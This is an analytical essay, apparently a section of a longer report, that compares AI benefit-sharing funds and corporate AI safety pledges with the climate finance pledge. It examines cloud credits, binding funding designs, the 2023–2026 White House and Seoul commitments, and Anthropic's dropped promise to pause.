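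The language coalition best specifies who owes what, because its secretariat will track each member separately. If one company does nothing, the others' work won't hide it, as it could for a country under the joint climate target. Its unit of measurement is much weaker, because "reaching" a person could mean that a farmer uses an AI adviser every week in her own language, or only that her language appears in a menu.

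Nobody keeps a common count of AI promises, and the existing lists contain oddities. Velasco and colleagues define funding commitments as development money, not commercial spending on infrastructure, but their examples include Microsoft's investments in Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil, which are largely cloud infrastructure. They also list the Brazilian investment as $14.7 billion, but Microsoft announced 14.7 billion reais, or about $2.7 billion. This is a small slip in a long paper, but a total built from press releases would contain many like it.

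### Cloud credits at list price

In another speech published by the United Nations, Guterres named "computing credits", or vouchers for time on a company's computers, among the ways to finance AI capacity. These credits could inflate AI finance totals much as loans counted at face value inflated climate finance totals, though this is an inference from the climate dispute, not a finding of any of these works.

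Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloud company donates credits worth $100 million at its list prices. Recipients use $60 million of them before they expire, and the computing costs the company half the list price to provide. The donation costs the company $30 million, but it will announce $100 million, and any total based on that announcement will include the full amount. A company that wants to look generous cheaply would have a reason to give credits instead of cash, just as climate finance donors had a reason to give loans instead of grants.

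Unlike a loan, a credit never has to be repaid, and a university that would otherwise have paid list price does gain $60 million. But big customers often negotiate discounts, so the list price can overstate what a government buying in bulk would pay for the same computing. Credits also tie the recipient to one supplier, which may gain a paying customer when the credits run out. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more because it lets them choose.

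Velasco and colleagues suggest safeguards for publicly financed computing, including price audits, competitive bidding, publication of contracts within 72 hours and public figures on how much of the capacity people use. Together these would show discounts from list prices and unused capacity. They would be easy to write into a new fund's rules but much harder to add once donors were used to reporting list prices.

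### Designs that tie the donor down

The UN's 2025 proposal describes how bonds help fund the vaccine alliance Gavi. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, which manages the scheme's finances, sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. For example, if a government pledges $50 million a year for 20 years, investors who want a 4% return will pay about $680 million today for those payments. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

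This takes the money out of the yearly budget fights that made climate finance so unsteady, and a government that stops paying breaks a legal obligation. But the bonds mostly make money available sooner. The donor in the example pays $1 billion in all, the vaccine programme gets $680 million before fees, and someone still has to decide which figure counts towards a target. Velasco and colleagues warn that rigid long-term commitments could lock countries into technology that becomes obsolete, so a twenty-year bond for AI would suit power supply and training better than a particular generation of chips.

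The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a formula to set each donor's share. Its Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Every three years, governments agree on a total and divide it among developed countries in proportion to their assessed contributions to the UN budget. The climate pledge had no such formula. The ozone fund's task was easier, though, because it pays the extra cost of replacing a known list of chemicals, and no one can yet itemize the cost of access to AI in the same way.

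Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause for companies. A company would promise, before it had made enormous profits, to give away part of them if they ever came. The share rises with profit as a percentage of world output. In the proposal's worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in a year when the world economy produces $268 trillion:

| Slice of profit | Amount | Rate | Owed |
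|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488 billion |

The company would owe almost a tenth of its profit. On the same scale, if world output is $120 trillion, a company with a large but more ordinary profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million, or 0.2% of its profit.

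The timing helps because giving away a tenth of a fortune is easier to accept before the fortune exists. It is also the weak point, because the company has every reason to reconsider once it has the money. Dennis and colleagues therefore think that companies are more likely to keep such a promise if it is legally binding from the start. They also point out that the sums could become too large for a profit-seeking company to justify to its shareholders as good publicity. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar aim but did not last long enough to be tested.

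Under the UN's 2025 proposal, large technology platforms would voluntarily donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the lower rate, raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions. The proposal is inspired by a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments that adopted the charge made airlines collect it, while the platforms would be free to stop donating. Even automatic funding can shrink. The UN's Adaptation Fund used to receive 2% of the carbon credits issued under an earlier climate treaty. When the carbon market declined, the fund had to rely on voluntary pledges, and it has since missed its fundraising goals.

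To find features that work across such schemes, Velasco and colleagues compared nine funds in health, climate, infrastructure and technology. They chose dissimilar funds, reasoning that a feature found in very different successful funds may carry over to AI. They identified five such features: shared control with independent review, local ownership, predictable money from several sources, measured results, and safeguards against fraud and conflicts of interest. They also found two recurring ways that funds fail. Profit-seeking companies can capture a fund, and a small group of donors can sway its agenda. For AI, they propose capping each contributor's share of the votes at 20%.

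The authors rightly call these patterns hypotheses. With only nine cases, they can't separate the effect of a fund's rules from the effect of its subject, and vaccines may simply be easier to fund and measure than climate adaptation. The two main models, Gavi and the Global Fund, are also imperfect examples, because the annexes list donor dominance or power imbalances for both. Still, the warning about a few dominant donors seems especially relevant to AI. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) calculates that three new AI philanthropic funds would give about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5% of their assets. That hypothetical annual payout is more than five times the UN fund's entire target.

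### Might markets do it anyway?

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that benefit sharing will be redundant. By January 2025, people in over 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, the price of using leading models was falling, and the main chatbots were available almost everywhere. Climate finance was different because no company was going to build sea walls in Bangladesh for profit, whereas many want to sell AI there.

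Cheap access doesn't reach everyone, though. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. At the start of 2025, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. allAfrica reports from the Barbados summit that AI models still perform far worse in many languages. The UN's 2025 proposal says that the countries with the least AI capacity find it extremely hard to attract private investors because the returns are too low for the risk.

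The objection therefore applies only to some promises. A pledge to give middle-income countries access to chatbots may only pay for what companies would have sold them anyway, while a pledge to bring electricity, internet connections and local-language data to the poorest countries probably adds something. The climate dispute involved the same additionality problem, but the baseline is even harder to set for AI because prices change so quickly. A fund could avoid part of the problem by paying only for projects that private investors were offered and turned down.

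### Would a binding rule scare donors away?

Governments wrote the word "voluntary" into the UN fund's mandate, and the platforms and AI companies have even less reason to accept an obligation. A fund with strict rules might attract so few of them that it would raise less money than one with loose rules.

Suppose a binding scheme would bring in $1 billion and a voluntary one would attract promises of $3 billion. The binding scheme raises more only if donors deliver less than a third of what they promise. By the OECD's count, developed countries delivered 83% of the climate pledge in 2020, and at that rate the voluntary scheme would raise about $2.5 billion. By Oxfam's stricter count, they delivered only 28–35% even in 2022, and at that rate the two schemes would raise about the same amount. The case for binding rules therefore depends partly on which count is right, and also on how much recipients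 gain from knowing when the money will arrive.

A fund can make joining voluntary but require each donor that joins to name its own sum, date and unit. This is a middle option between a treaty for everyone and a vague joint total. Gavi's bonds already go further, because the governments that chose to take part signed pledges that bind them for up to 20 years.

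## Does the warning apply to AI safety pledges and agreements?

Most AI safety pledges make clear who owes what, which the climate pledge did not. Donor countries promised the $100 billion jointly, whereas an AI company usually promises something about its own conduct, such as testing a model before releasing it. However, developing countries knew what sum the donors had promised them and could demand it at every climate conference. AI companies make their safety pledges to the public at large, so no specific group is owed what they promise, and it is left to researchers and journalists to notice when a company breaks a pledge.

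### The main pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, which listed them in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies agreed to let independent experts help test their systems before release and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out the same day that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

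*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies signed that May, is more exact. Each company promises to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how the company will stay below them. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't stay below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly.

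In September 2026, six companies signed another White House accord, on internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. It has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also set no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

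| Pledge | Signatories | Deadline | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 companies, later 16 | None | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Framework due by the February 2025 summit in Paris | The companies report on themselves |
| White House accord (2026) | 6 companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees |

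Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord had already promised outside testing in 2023. The accord's dates are new, but it partly repeats an old promise, as some donors' first climate pledges did in 2010.

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits who can reach its model weights, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple, which signed a year after the first group, to 83% for OpenAI.

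All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section says 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and nobody above 67%, the average can't exceed 21%.)

These scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, since the details could help a thief. Other scores are generous, such as the point Meta got for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether the companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the pledges, which is the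 additionality problem again. The 53% is therefore not the share of promises kept, and it shouldn't be compared with the OECD's figures for the climate pledge.

Part of the Seoul pledge is easier to check, because a framework either exists or doesn't. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. The deadline may still have helped, since companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

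Many of these frameworks commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The companies never agreed to those criteria and their field is young, so a low score isn't a broken promise. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could already do better. A bigger problem is that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company has broken its word.

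Stelling and colleagues found that some companies have also weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. A later outside review found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols, according to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones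 it had planned into industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The capability levels had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, the policy also says that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

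Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely agree, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

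They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Many readers thought the commitment was binding, and the company didn't correct them. The Copenhagen text was similarly ambiguous.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a company can delay a model without having promised to, and investors don't always react badly. But Anthropic chose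 the timing and length of this delay itself, so we can infer little from it about what the company would do if a failed safety test called for a delay of a year.

### What carries over from the climate pledge

The climate pledge's vague terms, self-reporting and lack of a penalty have close parallels in AI commitments. If anything, self-reporting is worse in AI. The OECD worked at the donors' request but applied one method to all of them, while each AI company describes its own conduct in its own way. Both fields also have the problem that promises outlast the people who made them. In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". It left office eighteen months later, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

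Four differences matter:

- **There are few promisors.** Six companies signed the 2026 accord, against some two dozen donors behind the climate pledge. This makes failure less likely, because outsiders can watch six companies closely and the companies can more easily coordinate. But a single defection does more damage. Norway's climate money is still useful if the United States doesn't pay, whereas one company's restraint achieves much less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.
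- **The promisors compete directly.** This makes failure more likely. A government that pays its share of climate finance loses some money, but a company that pauses may lose its customers and its lead. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let all of them loosen their standards together.
- **Deadlines are months away.** This makes failure less likely, since the managers who make a promise will probably still be there when it falls due. The climate pledge gave governments more than a decade. However, short deadlines suit simple tasks such as hiring an auditor, and a company can meet one without becoming any safer. Even short deadlines can slip. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to allow testing before release, but by late April three hadn't yet given the UK's AI safety institute the agreed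 access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.
- **Conduct is harder to measure than money.** This makes failure more likely and harder to spot. Climate donors argued over which dollars to count, but Anthropic was sometimes unsure whether its own models had crossed the thresholds that triggered its promises. Because crossing one would bring expensive obligations, the company also had a reason not to declare it.

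The two helpful differences apply mostly to promises that are easy to keep and visible to outsiders, such as publishing a document. Competition and poor measurement matter most for promises that are hard to keep and hard for outsiders to check, such as guarding model weights against foreign spies or pausing development. These promises would also matter most in an emergency, so the climate pledge is probably too mild a warning for them.

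### Restraint in return for benefits

States might also accept limits on their own AI development in return for a share of the benefits. Michel Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considers how the United States could make such an offer, for example by giving allies monitored access to its best models while they work to stop weaponised AI from spreading. A rival such as China would probably want more before giving up its most advanced projects, perhaps including real power over how the United States uses its own systems.

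Other governments would accept only if they believed the United States would deliver. Justen lists several tools that could help, and the climate pledge had few of them:

| Tool | In an AI agreement | In the $100 billion pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The United States makes and keeps smaller promises first | The money arrived two years late, by the OECD's count |
| Verification | International inspectors, as at nuclear sites, and states checking one another | The OECD counted at the donors' request |
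| Phased steps | Each side takes small steps that it can reverse | No targets between 2012 and 2020 |
| Treaty | Legally binding, and ratified by Congress | A political agreement |
| Escrow | A state that breaks the deal loses money held by a third party | No penalty |

Negotiators can write most of these tools into an agreement, but governments may not ratify it. The Council of Europe's AI convention would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but as of March 2026 none of its signatories had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). A government has to build a track record over years rather than write it into an agreement, and the other side will look at its promises in other fields.

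Justen argues, for example, that backing away from NATO guarantees would make later American commitments less credible. By the same reasoning, the climate finance record should also count against them, especially the large American shortfall that the ODI researchers calculated. A record of late payment matters more for AI agreements than for climate finance because the recipient gives up more while it waits. A sea wall is still useful if it arrives two years late, but a country that halts its AI programme and then waits two years for access to American models may find that its engineers have left and its rivals are far ahead, so it could not restart from where it stopped. Justen adds that promises of benefits the provider can withdraw, such as online access to a model, need to be more credible than promises of cash.

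The climate record may be too pessimistic a guide in one respect. Donors had little to lose by paying climate finance late. The United States, however, would be paying for restraint it wanted, and the other country could start building again if the payments stopped. This gives the United States a good reason to pay, at least while the two sides are fairly close.

Justen worries that a state far ahead in AI might become so rich and secure that it could break nearly any agreement with little harm to itself. The risk of losing $50 billion held in escrow would give it a strong reason to keep making payments of $10 billion a year, but only a weak reason to share a technology worth trillions. Other states might refuse a deal because they expected the leading state to break it, even if they were wrong. A good track record would also help less by then, because it would show how the state behaved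 when breaking its word would still have hurt it.

Justen leaves this problem open. One partial answer is for the leading state to hand over something early that it can't take back, such as money or infrastructure, so that less depends on its later goodwill. The climate pledge instead left the full sum until the end of the decade.

### Can a pledge become a law?

The best argument for voluntary pledges is that they are quick and can prepare the way for something stronger. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, but the law entered into force only in August 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of seeing it. Pledges also create a public standard. Without the White House text, Wang and colleagues would have had nothing to score the companies against. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial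 Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the think tank CNAS, its Paul Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding rules.

Some binding rules have followed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks, as does the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund agree that such policies served as a foundation. On this point AI has done better than climate finance, where an unenforceable pledge led to another unenforceable goal fifteen years later.

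The pledges deserve only part of the credit, though. The EU proposed its law two years before the White House commitments, so the companies' frameworks could have shaped its details but not the decision to legislate. California's maximum fine for one violation is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81 billion, about 81,000 times that amount, when it went public in November 2026. Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, although the EU's code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

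The United States still has no comparable federal law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later the White House replaced them in practice with another pledge. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball, who calls the new pledge a stopgap. A pledge can also make a law less likely if it lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

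Some companies now say they want binding rules. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI is backing a federal bill called FRONTIER. Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic really couldn't hold back alone, it should push harder for rules that apply to everyone. In the November essay that announced the training delay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for blocking models whose safety hasn't kept pace with their capabilities.
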